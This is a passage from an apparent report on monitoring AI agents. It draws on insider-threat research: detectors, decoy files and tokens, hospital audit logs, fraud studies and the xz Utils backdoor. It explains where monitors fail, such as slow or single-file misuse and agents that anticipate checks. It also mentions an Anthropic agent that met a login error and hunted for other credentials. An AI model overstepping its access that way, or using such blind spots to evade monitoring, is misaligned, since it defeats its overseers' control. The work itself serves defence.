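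Training can also make an agent behave strategically even if it never reasons about being caught. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines an incentive as anything in training that makes a behaviour more likely. The researchers trained two language models together, one to solve programming problems and the other to audit the solutions, and adjusted the rewards as the models adapted. This reduced hallucinations in the code by as much as 52% compared with the best baselines. In their theory, as in the basic inspection game, stronger penalties for the solver also weaken the auditor's incentive to check. The argument applies most directly to developers who train agents on a monitor's verdicts. An agent whose weights stay fixed after release can't adapt in this way until the next version.

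Kim and colleagues offer another defence of the strategic assumption. In their proposals, the attacker can be a person who feeds malicious input to a model, or a stand-in for the worst possible failure. They consider it conservative to assume that the attacker sees the whole policy, because a policy that works against such an attacker should also work in milder conditions.

Being conservative increases the loss if the agent isn't strategic, though. Suppose misuse is equally likely to affect each of the three assets, whatever the owner checks. Always checking the key then leaves an average loss of 6.7, while the equalised policy leaves 9.5. If the owner isn't sure which kind of agent it has, always checking the key is better unless the chance that the agent is strategic exceeds six in seven.

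The owner has a better option with two checks a day.

| Policy with two checks a day | Expected loss, strategic opponent | Average loss, misuse at random |
|---|---|---|
| The key and the same small asset every day | 10 | 3.3 |
| The key, and one of the small assets at random | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Equalised gain | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Always checking the key and choosing the second check at random is optimal against random misuse and nearly optimal against a strategic opponent. An owner with only a few critical assets could apply the same rule by reviewing every action on those assets and sampling the rest, without first determining whether its agents anticipate checks.

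## Experiments on detecting insiders in activity logs

Most experiments on finding rare misuse among ordinary actions concern people, not AI agents. Employees who misuse their access pose a similar problem, because they have permission for most of what they do and most of their log entries are ordinary. Insider-threat detectors use records of logins, file access, email, web browsing and removable drives to rank users or days by how unusual they look. Researchers then check how high the malicious ones rank.

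That check requires knowing which entries are malicious, and real companies rarely know. Few cases are confirmed, and the logs are private. Researchers therefore simulate a whole company, add invented misuse to a real company's logs, or ask volunteers to act as thieves.

### Simulated companies and inserted insiders

The CERT datasets, named after a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, simulate a whole company. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer describe generating 500 days of logs for every workstation in a large organisation. Each simulated employee has colleagues, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction that changes over time. When someone is laid off, their friends become less satisfied and start arriving late. The data also include a few threat scenarios, which counter-intelligence experts helped design. In one, an employee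 whose group has lost most of its staff becomes angry and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that a test on simulated logs can confirm that a detector finds the people who use removable drives the most, but not that those people are more likely to be thieves, because the designers of the logs decided who the thieves were and how they would behave.

Simulated companies may also be too easy. According to Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat defenses* (2025), detectors trained on datasets such as CERT often fail in live networks. The tool in question, Chimera, has language models play the employees, which produces more varied logs. Its project page, *Dataset and Source Code*, reports that existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.83 on Chimera's logs and 0.99 on CERT. (The F1 score combines the share of flags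 that are correct with the share of malicious cases flagged, and 1 is perfect.)

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for a more realistic test in its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) programme. It obtained logs from a real company, whose identity remains secret, with about 5,500 computer users. A red team, a group that plays the attackers, added the actions of imaginary insiders to the records of real employees in suitable jobs. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues explain in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* that fictional narratives specified what the insiders would do.

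PRODIGAL was one of the systems ADAMS tested. Its developers submitted their results before learning what misuse the red team had inserted. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues report on the first two months in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. The average user took about 1,000 recorded actions a day, and the inserted misuse affected about 0.08% of user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day).

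*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues) extends the test to 16 months, with 54 instances of 28 scenarios. In one scenario, three employees stole documents to start a rival company. The red team inserted two such trios in October 2012, and only about 0.5% of their actions that month were malicious. Out of about 150,000 user-days, PRODIGAL's best detector ranked the first malicious day of one trio 17th and of the other 13th. An analyst working down that list would have had a lead on both trios within 17 reviews. However, the best detector changed from month to month, and the developers could identify it only afterwards.

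### Scoring by the most extreme days

Someone who steals data over a week may do nothing unusual on most of those days. Cain and Beadles (2026), in *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery*, studied how to turn daily scores into a judgement about a longer period. From release 4.2 of the CERT data, they took 12 measures of login, device, file, email and web activity for each hour of a user's day. They recorded each measure both as a "mask", which showed only whether there was any activity in that hour, and as the amount of activity.

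The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Cain and Beadles trained it on days before any misuse, so it reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. Each day's score is the size of its reconstruction error.

The scores were judged by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged days that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious days that are flagged. The area is roughly the average precision as the threshold loosens until every malicious day is flagged, and a perfect ranking has an area of 1. The area was 0.714 for the mask alone, 0.159 for the amounts alone and 0.234 for a standard autoencoder. Adding the amounts to the mask raised it only to 0.716, so the timing of people's activity was evidently far more useful for detection than the amount.

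For longer periods, Cain and Beadles grouped days into six-day runs and counted a run as malicious if any day in it was malicious. Scoring each run by its two most unusual days gave an area of 0.836, and using the top three gave 0.768. They report that adding up all six did worse but give no figure. A random ranking would have scored about 0.13.

The extreme days worked best because the simulated insiders concentrated their misuse in one or two days, so the scores for the other days added only noise. To illustrate how large this effect can be, suppose that scores on honest days vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that misuse adds 4 points in total over six days. If both methods allow a false alarm in 1% of honest runs, they detect the following shares of malicious runs.

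| Where the 4 points fall | Highest single day | Sum of all six days |
|---|---|---|
| All on one day | 86% | 24% |
| Spread evenly | 7% | 24% |

If the slow misuse in the second row continued at the same daily rate for 60 days, the sum over all 60 days would detect it more than 99% of the time, and the highest single day about 10% of the time. This difference is the reason to keep running totals over long periods. Cain and Beadles left out all campaigns longer than a week, so their results don't contradict this.

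The scenario writers also decided how concentrated the misuse would be. PRODIGAL's imaginary insiders were active on seven or eight days a month on average, again one or two days in six. This is weak confirmation, because CERT also led PRODIGAL's red team. The owner of a critical asset can keep both kinds of score with little extra effort, because both use the same daily figures.

The area of 0.836 would be much lower in a real company, where malicious activity is rarer. Cain and Beadles tested only users who turn malicious at some point, and about 13% of the runs were malicious. If a detector flags half of the malicious runs and 1% of the harmless ones, 88% of its flags are correct at a base rate of 13%, but only 4% are correct at PRODIGAL's rate of 0.08%.

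The method is also poorly suited to detecting low-signature actions. If a user who is already opening files at 3 p.m. also opens a signing key, the mask for that hour stays the same and the file count rises by one, so the day isn't extreme by any of the detector's measures.

### Misuse found per review

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, barely measures how well a detector finds rare misuse. A detector that never flagged anything would have been 99.92% accurate on PRODIGAL's data. Many researchers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious day ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

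AUC measures the whole ranking, but reviewers see only the top. In a month with 150,000 user-days, a malicious day that ranks above 97% of the harmless ones still has about 4,500 harmless days above it.

Senator and colleagues also counted the malicious user-days near the top of each list, so readers can compare detectors by what reviewers would have found. The table gives results for two detectors in September 2012, when there were 98 malicious user-days. The first looks for any unusual combination of behaviours, and the second for one kind of theft, in which a leader recruits colleagues.

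| User-days reviewed | Found by general detector (AUC 0.970) | Found by specialised detector (AUC 0.806) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 | 12 |
| 500 | 3 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

With 500 reviews, the general detector finds 0.6 malicious days per hundred reviews and the specialised one finds 8.6. At ten minutes each, 500 reviews would take one person about two weeks. The general detector starts to find more than the specialised one somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 reviews, and 5,000 reviews would take five people the whole month. A company that chose by AUC would pick the general detector, which is the wrong choice unless it has a team of that size.

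The specialised detector's success was partly lucky, because its designers didn't know what the red team would insert and the scenario happened to resemble the one they had in mind. It also ignored 33 of the malicious days because they didn't fit its assumptions. Still, Goldberg and colleagues saw a similar pattern in later months, when specialised detectors often ranked a few well-matched days very high and did poorly on the rest. An automatic combination of many detectors had an average AUC of 0.85, better than most of the specialised ones. For a team with little review time and a short list of critical assets, a few high-ranking leads are probably more useful than good average performance.

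Counting malicious days per review also has faults. The 98 malicious days belonged to 13 people, and finding one day may be enough to expose a person, or even a whole group. Goldberg and colleagues therefore want at least one lead from each scenario near the top of the list. They also point out that the true precision is unknown because nobody has checked the real employees. The tests count all the company's own activity as legitimate, so some false alarms may have been real misconduct.

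Like a plain count of flags, these figures don't measure how much damage each theft would do. A detector that found only three of the 98 malicious days could be better than one that found the other 95, if the thefts on those three days would have done more damage than the rest combined.

### Unexpected files and valuable files

Detectors that analyze individual files come closer to what the owner of a critical asset needs. *Detecting Insider Information Theft Using Features from File Access Logs* (Gates, Li and colleagues) scored how unexpected each file was for the person who opened it, using a year of logs from a company's source-code repository with about 2,000 users and 512,000 files.

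Their main score uses the folder structure. For each file that a user opens, the detector finds the nearest file in the user's history and counts the steps from the new file up to the first folder that contains both. It compares this with the number of steps to the top of the repository:

score = log(steps to shared folder + 1) / log(steps to top + 1)

A file the user has opened before scores 0. If a new file is five steps from the top and the user has opened another file in the same folder, the score is log 2 / log 6, or about 0.39. If the user has only worked in entirely different parts of the repository, the score is 1. Another version ignores folders and treats two files as similar if the same people tend to open both.

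Gates and colleagues then averaged each user's scores for the latest period and compared the result with the histories of all other users. An employee who moves to a new project departs from their own history but may behave just like their new colleagues. The detector multiplied this measure of abnormality by the number of files new to the user, so that large thefts would stand out.

To test the detector, the researchers inserted 24 imaginary thefts of at least 500 files each. For thefts of 1,000 to 2,500 files, it caught about 80% with a false positive rate of 2.5%, even when the user's history already included one of the stolen files. Simply counting the new files caught as many, but with a false positive rate of just under 5%. In a company with 2,000 users, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms per period and the simple count just under 100. If one user is a thief, about 1.6%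 of the users flagged by the detector would be thieves, compared with 0.8% for the simple count. Gates and colleagues accept that even a 2.5% rate may produce too many false alarms for some companies to investigate.

The detector would almost certainly miss the theft of a single file. The average user opened about 300 new files in the test period, so one more hardly changes the total or the average, whatever the file contains.

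None of the detectors in these experiments used the value of an asset. Gates and colleagues mention an existing approach, FuzzyMLS, that estimates the risk of access to each file and adds up the risks. They rejected it as inflexible and costly to deploy, and did not test it. PRODIGAL computed more than 100 features of users' behaviour, including counts of print jobs and of files on removable drives, but it did not give more weight to files whose loss would be worse.

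Al Tabash and Happa, in *Insider-Threat Detection using Gaussian Mixture Models and Sensitivity Profiles*, let analysts make the detector more sensitive to an employee who is about to leave or has money problems, and less sensitive to one who has just started a new project. In the expected-loss rule, this changes the probability of harm but not the loss. Murphy, Berk and Gregorio-de Souza, in *Decision Support Procedure in the Insider Threat Domain*, consider a user's access to sensitive resources, but only near the end, when an analyst decides whether to refer a case to a superior. A person who looked normal while reading one critical file would probably never have reached the analyst's list.

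These experiments neither support nor refute the argument for multiplying probability by loss, which comes from theory and from fields such as auditing. However, one of PRODIGAL's results suggests that detectors should have separate features for rarely used assets. When Senator and colleagues removed 29 features that hardly varied among users, the general detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. A count of signing-key reads would be such a feature, since it is nearly always zero for most employees.

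A company could also multiply each file's unexpectedness by its value before adding up the scores, once it had calibrated the scores as probabilities.

### Decoy assets

A decoy asset is a fake file or credential that the owner plants so that any access to it is informative. Honest agents read a real signing key all the time, but nobody needs a decoy for their work, so honest access to it is rare and the likelihood ratio is high.

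Suppose an agent looking for credentials to misuse opens a decoy in one session out of five, and an honest agent does so in one session out of 10,000. Opening the decoy then multiplies the odds of misuse by 2,000, so a prior chance of one in a million becomes about 0.2%. If a $10 million key is at risk and a review prevents the loss half the time, the review is worth about $10,000. A session in which the agent leaves the decoy alone lowers the odds of misuse by only a fifth.

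The loss in this calculation has to be the value of the real assets the agent could reach. The decoy is worth nothing, so a monitor that looked up its value in an inventory would rate the access as unimportant.

Ben Salem's 2012 Columbia University thesis, *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, tested decoys against masqueraders, people using somebody else's account. The decoys were fake documents such as tax returns, medical records and credit card statements. Each had a hidden code in its header, and a program on the computer raised an alert whenever anyone read, copied or zipped a file with that code.

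One study measured how often people set off decoys on their own computers. Fifty-two computer science students, in four groups of 13, placed 1,300 decoys. Each student placed 10, 20, 30 or 40, depending on the group. They chose names and folders that would tempt a thief but that they would recognise themselves. For example, one student named a decoy after a tax return for "Sylvia", although he knew nobody of that name. Some students still opened their own decoys by accident.

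In a second study, volunteers played masqueraders on computers with 10 to 40 decoys, without knowing whether the computers had any decoys. Well-placed decoys exposed all the masqueraders within ten minutes. This result depends on the intruder having to search. Ben Salem's masqueraders had to look through many files because they were looking for information worth money on a stranger's computer.

Ben Salem also combined decoys with a detector that learned how each owner normally searched for files. The search detector alone caught all of the simulated masqueraders, with a false positive rate of 1.12%. Checking its alarms against access to decoys cut the rate to 0.77%. Both rates are measured per short stretch of computer use. If each stretch lasts two minutes, a person who works for eight hours sets off nearly three false alarms a day without decoys and nearly two with them. A company with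 1,000 such employees would still have almost 2,000 false alarms to review each day with decoys.

A decoy has to be easy for intruders to find and easy for legitimate users to avoid, and these aims conflict. *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011) describes its two user studies as investigating such trade-offs. *Deep Down the Rabbit Hole* (2021) notes that decoy documents can disrupt normal work and that legitimate users may find them by mistake. Making decoys less convincing isn't a good solution. In a small, informal check, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) found that storage folders with obviously fake contents attracted much less attention from intruders than folders with plausible ones.

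Accidental access could be a bigger problem with AI agents than with people. An agent that searches a whole project for a word may open every file in it, including the decoys, and it can't know that Sylvia doesn't exist. If honest agents opened a decoy in one session out of 50, the likelihood ratio in the example would fall from 2,000 to 10, and a review would be worth about $50, the same as it costs.

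Ben Salem distinguishes masqueraders, who have no right to be on the computer, from insiders, who have permission to look around. Opening any file is evidence against a masquerader, but the stronger evidence against an insider comes from using what a decoy contains. An AI agent is more like an insider, so the owner can plant a fake access token and raise an alarm when somebody presents it to a server, which an ordinary text search would never do. Such a token might have caught the agent in Anthropic's log that met a login error and looked for other tokens, if the agent had tried the fake one. Murphy and colleagues suggest that access to a decoy file could start an investigation automatically, which seems reasonable when somebody has tried to use a decoy token.

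Decoys don't help when the agent has no need to search, so its actions in those cases still need direct review. For example, an agent publishing a release already has the location of the signing key, and one fixing a noisy log already has the oversight code open.

### From simulated employees to AI agents

The simulated employees in the CERT data keep office hours and arrive late when they are unhappy, whereas an AI agent may run at any hour. Cain and Beadles's detector got most of its power from the hours in which people were active, and that information might be worthless for agents. Their result also depended heavily on the length of the period scored, with an area under the curve of 0.714 for 24-hour periods and 0.277 for 12-hour ones. We can't determine the right period for an agent from human data, because an agent may take as many actions in an hour as an employee takes in a day.

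Comparing an agent with its peers also works differently from comparing an employee with colleagues. Gates and colleagues could treat a user as suspicious for behaving unlike everyone else because 2,000 people rarely change their habits at once. A company's agents may all run on the same model, and an update can change all of them at once. If they all started reading credentials they didn't need, none would look unusual beside the others.

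Misuse by AI agents is also likely to differ from misuse by human insiders. The insiders in CERT's scenarios have motives such as anger over layoffs, and they know that they are doing wrong. The kind of overeagerness seen in Anthropic's agents can begin halfway through a legitimate task, without any of the earlier signs written into CERT's scenarios. Language models did generate Chimera's logs, but they were playing employees, so the logs show how models imitate office workers.

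A simulation cannot supply the two numbers that matter most in weighting actions: how often real misuse occurs and how much money a file's owner would lose if it leaked. Glasser and Lindauer were free to choose the share of malicious users in their data, and their simulated files have no real owners.

PRODIGAL's method would transfer to monitoring AI agents better than the CERT data would. AI developers have huge logs of what their agents do, and a red team could insert harmful actions into those logs without telling the people who build the monitor. The developers could then measure false alarms on real work and count how often honest agents open decoys. They would still have to guess what misuse looks like, so in each likelihood ratio they would know the probability of the evidence under harmless behavior much better than its probability under misuse.

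## Records of human insiders in banks, hospitals and software projects

Records of real offences can show some things that simulated logs can't, such as how long the misuse went on, how much damage it did and who noticed it. The offences in this section took place in banks, hospitals and an open-source software project, where people's ordinary work gave them access to something valuable.

### Fraud in US financial services

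Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 80 fraud cases from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. The researchers came from the division of the Software Engineering Institute that gave the CERT datasets their name. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds and outsiders committed 13. The researchers chose insider cases in which someone had used a computer system to defraud a US organisation, and left out simple thefts from cash drawers. A conviction, confession or other reliable evidence confirmed each insider fraud, and the files described it in enough detail. Courts convicted 66 of the 67 insiders.

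Few of the offenders needed technical skill. In 52 of the 80 cases, they used access that the organisation had given them at some point.

On average, the insiders had worked for their employers for more than five years before they began to steal. In the 47 cases with known dates, it then took an average of almost 32 months for anyone to detect the fraud. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months cost an average of $479,000, only 25% more than the $382,750 average for shorter ones, and Cummings and colleagues found no clear correlation between duration and damage.

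The slower offenders took small amounts many times. Their cases averaged 132 thefts, or 58 excluding one person who stole 756 times. This suggests an average of very roughly $3,600 to $8,300 per theft, less than the $10,000 at which a manager has to approve a transaction in the researchers' example. Cummings and colleagues therefore recommend controls for small thefts over long periods as well as for large, quick ones. A running total for each employee or account would be one such control.

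The files didn't show how 45% of the frauds were detected. Among the rest, routine or surprise audits detected 41%, and other non-technical means, such as customers' complaints and colleagues' suspicions, detected 39%. Fraud-monitoring software detected only 6%, which was just a few cases.

In one case, a branch manager passed on the account details of 25 customers over three months, and his accomplices used them to steal $228,000. Branch managers open customers' accounts all the time, but each of these lookups led to an average loss of about $9,000. Investigators learned of the thefts from customers' complaints. The access logs became useful once the complaints had shown which 25 accounts to compare, and investigators then traced the leak to the manager.

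Someone also has to add up the complaints. At another bank, a temporary employee stole 12 deposits worth more than $92,000. All 12 customers complained that the money hadn't reached their accounts, but the bank didn't investigate until the twelfth complaint.

### What detected cases leave out

A study of prosecuted fraud leaves out fraud that nobody discovered and much of the fraud that employers did discover. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that many employers don't prosecute, because cases are difficult, sentences are mild, the sums may be too small to justify the cost, and publicity can hurt the company.

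Court records can understate how often software detects fraud. Suppose that employees commit 100 frauds at a group of banks. Software stops 60 in the first week, and the banks quietly dismiss the employees. Audits and complaints expose another 30, which end in court, and nobody finds the last ten. A researcher who studied the court cases would conclude that software detected nothing, although it caught 60 of the 90 detected frauds. Cummings and colleagues note that their own figure of 6% for detection by software may be too low for the same reason.

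Leaving out some frauds could make the average duration too short or too long. Undiscovered frauds may last longest, so omitting them would lower the average, while omitting frauds that employers stopped early would raise it.

The way cases are selected can also hide the relationship between a fraud's duration and its losses. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries that members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners investigated, whether or not anyone went to court. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that lasted up to six months and 28 times as much, $1.115 million, for those that lasted more than five years. If short frauds mostly reach the Secret Service when their losses are unusually large, the short cases in its files will look almost as costly as the long ones. That would explain at least part of the difference between the two studies, although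 one compares averages and the other medians.

In ACFE's cases, tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, and automated transaction monitoring 5% or less. But the frauds exposed by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, compared with twelve months for those exposed by tips.

Neither study has a comparison group of honest employees, so these records aren't enough to calculate the likelihood ratios that a monitor needs. For example, about two-thirds of the insiders in the 2012 study were women, but Cummings and colleagues suggest this may only reflect who held the relevant jobs.

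### Lookups of patient records

A curious hospital employee can breach a patient's privacy with a single lookup, and the log entry looks like thousands of others. Hospitals can't prevent this by giving each employee access to only a few patients' records, because staff change departments often and a doctor who can't open a record in an emergency may harm the patient. They therefore allow broad access and keep logs. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011), hospitals commonly examined these logs only after a complaint or to protect well-known patients. Watching well-known patients' records is a simple form of weighting monitoring by the value of the asset.

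Fabbri and LeFevre tried to reduce the number of record lookups that reviewers have to examine. Their method searches the hospital's other records for a reason why an employee would open a particular patient's record. If a patient, Alice, had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why Dr Dave opened her record. If Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, the same appointment explains Nick's lookup. An appointment with somebody unconnected to the employee doesn't count. The system sets aside the lookups it can explain and leaves the rest for reviewers.

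The researchers tested the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. The hospital had no list of who worked with whom, so the researchers grouped employees who tended to open the same patients' records. One group contained staff from the cancer centre, and another contained psychiatric staff and the medical students training with them that week. With these groups, the method explained over 94% of accesses on the last day.

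Most of that success came from a very lenient rule that counts a lookup as explained if the same employee has opened the same record before. The log contained about 500,000 different pairs of employee and patient, so roughly 4 million of the 4.5 million lookups were repeats. Appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of first lookups. Adding the groups and the hospital's records of tests, medication and X-rays raised this to about 73%.

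Looser explanations also cover more lookups made for no good reason. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake lookups, which paired employees and patients at random. At one level of grouping, about 93% of the explained lookups were real. When they added the extra records, the share fell to 66%. Because there were as many fake lookups as real ones, real lookups were about 13 times as likely as fake ones to have an explanation in the first case, and about twice as likely in the second.

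The fake lookups were also easier to reject than real snooping would be. An employee who snoops doesn't choose a patient at random, and may well look up a colleague or celebrity being treated on the ward where they work, in which case the method would count the lookup as explained.

Even 94% is too low to make manual review practical. If the rate held all week, about 270,000 lookups would remain, and spending one minute on each would take more than 110 full-time employees. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) added patients' diagnoses as another source of explanations. The developers of a later commercial version advertised in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) that it filtered out 95–99% of accesses. At 99%, a hospital of this size would still have 45,000 lookups a week to rank or sample.

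An explanation for an access lowers the probability of misuse but not the loss if misuse occurs, so the most valuable assets may need review even when an explanation exists. Suppose one in 200,000 explained accesses is misuse, and a $50 review prevents the loss half of the time. Reviewing an explained access to a $10 million asset then saves $25 on average, which is less than the review costs. For a $100 million asset, the average saving is $250, so the owner should review the access.

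### Email warnings after a first offence

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested the effect of a quick response by a hospital. Between January and July 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without authorisation. The researchers randomly selected 219 of them to receive an email that night. The email said that their access had been identified, that there was no known work-related reason for it, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital postponed all disciplinary action until the trial ended.

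Four of the warned employees (2%) committed another violation during the trial, compared with 90 of the unwarned ones (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, about a quarter of them within ten days of the first.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one hospital. The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, although the text describes random selection, and its description of the statistics includes a sentence about Medicaid costs that evidently belongs to another study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The trial counted only violations that the monitoring system could detect, so a warned employee who asked a colleague to look something up would appear to have stopped.

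Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. Fabbri and LeFevre's rule for repeated access would have explained all 313. A first lookup can justify a second only if the first had a good reason, so an auditor should check the reason for the original access before setting repeated ones aside.

The trial also shows that a review can help even after the first harm is done. The emails could not undo the first lookup, but each one prevented about 1.4 later lookups on average. The owner of an asset should count such preventable losses when deciding whether a late review is worthwhile. There may be none if the first access can do all the damage, as with a leaked signing key.

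### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a small open-source package for compressing data, which a volunteer maintained. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) puts the number of packages that used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system, at nearly 30,000. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute, and more than two years of apparently useful work earned this person the role of trusted maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor, which is code that gives an outsider secret access. On affected machines, the holder of a particular key could have taken control through OpenSSH, software that administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

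Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why a development version of Debian had slowed down. He noticed that remote logins were using more processing power than they should and traced the cause to xz Utils. The public learned of the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days after the first affected release and before most servers had installed an affected version.

According to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), only eight of Jia Tan's commits (saved changes to the code) contained malicious code, and most of the other activity was normal for an open-source project. Participants at a government summit on software supply chains, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), said it was important to know who develops a piece of software and how far to trust them. In 2023, Jia Tan's record would have passed a check for trustworthiness. An identity check might have worked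 better, since nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is.

Weighting packages by how much other software depends on them would have made xz Utils look more important. It was a small package, but what relied on it made it among the more critical ones, just as a credential's importance depends on what it gives access to. The weighting would have had to include indirect dependencies, though. OpenSSH doesn't normally use xz Utils, and did so on some systems only because several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH. To include this dependency, an inventory would have had to be based on the finished systems rather than on OpenSSH's own requirements.

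The main benefit of a higher weight would have been to justify an independent review of every change. It would not have shown which commits were malicious, because it would have applied to all of them. Suppose a reviewer had a 30% chance of recognising the harm in each of the eight commits. If these chances were independent, reviewing a random tenth of all commits would have exposed the backdoor about 22% of the time, and reviewing every commit about 94%. If the misses were perfectly correlated, which is plausible for commits with the same author and purpose, reviewing every commit would have exposed it only 30% of the time.

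Someone would also have had to pay for the reviews. A volunteer could hardly have afforded them, but the companies that relied on the package had the most to lose and could have paid.

Freund noticed by luck that the behaviour of a critical system had changed, without knowing which component had caused it. Companies can look for such changes on purpose. For example, a company could measure its login software before and after every update and investigate any difference that the update doesn't explain. This would protect the critical asset even if the inventory of its dependencies were incomplete, although it would miss a backdoor that didn't affect anything the company measured.

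### How the offences came to light

| Offences | Automated alert | Audit | Complaint, suspicion or tip | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud (Cummings and colleagues) | 6% | 41% | 39% | Not reported |
| Fraud in all industries (ACFE) | 5% or less | 15% (internal) | 43% | 5% or less |
| Patient-record lookups (Jiang and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xz Utils | No | No | No | Yes |

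The figure in the hospital row is 100% because the trial included only employees whom the monitoring system had flagged, so it doesn't show that the system caught everyone who snooped. The xz Utils row is a single case that became famous partly because of how Freund found it.

The difference between the first two rows and the others is still informative, because victims complain only if they notice something. A bank customer can see that money is missing, but a patient can't see that a stranger has read their record, and the owner of a signing key can't see that it has been copied, since the key still works. Complaints and tips therefore probably won't expose as high a share of low-signature actions by AI agents as they did of frauds.

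Showing access records to an asset's owner can make such actions easier to notice. Fabbri and LeFevre wanted patients to be able to log in and see who had opened their records and why. The engineer responsible for a signing key could receive a similar list of the agents that had read the key and the release each read was for. If the list showed a read for a Tuesday release, an engineer who knew there had been no release that day would spot the error, while a general reviewer would miss it.

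### Which lessons apply to AI agents

Cummings and colleagues organise their account of fraud around the "fraud triangle", a theory that the criminologist Donald Cressey developed in the 1950s from interviews with imprisoned embezzlers. According to Cressey, fraud requires an opportunity, a pressure such as debts or medical bills, and a rationalisation such as a plan to pay the money back.

The concept of opportunity applies directly to AI agents. An agent with unnecessary access to a key can misuse it for any reason, and companies can remove that access without understanding why the agent might misuse it. Cummings and colleagues likewise recommend restricting access to what each job requires and having more than one person verify transactions.

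Pressure and rationalisation carry over much less well to AI agents. The 2012 recommendations include helping employees through financial difficulties and looking for unexplained wealth, but an AI agent has no personal finances. If an agent oversteps to finish a task, the closest equivalent to pressure may be an obstacle such as a failed login, which a monitor can see in the log.

Explanation-based auditing should work better for agents than for hospital staff. Much of the difficulty at Michigan came from missing information about who worked with whom and who had asked for what. An agent usually has a written task, and the organization using it can record which credentials the task requires. But the explanation has to come from records the agent can't edit, because a work ticket is weak evidence that anyone wanted the work done if the agent could have created the ticket itself.

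A long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. The bank insiders had typically worked honestly for years, and Jia Tan had contributed for more than two years. Cummings and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which an organisation relaxes its controls over a trusted manager, so it discovers less wrongdoing and trusts the manager even more. The median loss was $200,106 when a manager committed the fraud and $112,188 when a more junior employee did. A company could fall into the same trap if it stopped reviewing an agent's actions on critical assets after a year without incidents, especially if few of the reviews would have detected misuse.

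Surprise audits are harder to assess. In ACFE's data, frauds lasted a median of eight months at organisations that used them and sixteen at those that didn't. However, 52% of organisations with at least 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also more likely to have every other control, which may explain some of the difference. Deterrence may explain some of it too. Only the part that comes from discovering fraud sooner would carry over to an agent that audits don't deter.

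Job rotation and mandatory holidays help because someone new looks at the work. Replacing one copy of an AI model with another would probably achieve little, because both copies are likely to misjudge the same things. Giving the work to a different model or to a person would be more like rotating human staff.

The email warnings depend most on human psychology. The employees who received them learned that someone was watching, remembered it for months, and had jobs to lose. Even among people, deterrence varies with circumstances. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one Taiwanese medical centre, found that the certainty of punishment had less effect on employees' intention to comply when they perceived more monitoring. Game-theoretic models for prioritising alerts assume that potential offenders weigh the chance of being caught,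 and the hospital trial suggests that many people respond to evidence of being watched.

An AI agent may not remember a warning once its session ends, and another copy of the same model never received it. The developer can put the warning in every agent's instructions, but knowing the rule may not deter an agent from breaking it. Changing permissions is more dependable because it doesn't rely on deterrence. If a hospital had blocked each of the 225 unwarned employees from reopening the same patient's record, it would have prevented 313 of the 326 repeat violations. The equivalent for an AI agent is to withdraw access to an asset after the first unexplained read, both for that agent and for every copy of the model that has the same task.

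## Records of monitoring at AI developers

AI developers run thousands of agents on their own code and infrastructure, so their monitors check real work involving credentials, model weights and oversight code. Few companies publish figures on this monitoring, and most of the published figures come from the companies that built the monitors. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only companies known to have released information about offline monitoring, in which a monitor reviews actions after the agent has taken them. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside AI companies, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part.

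### OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents

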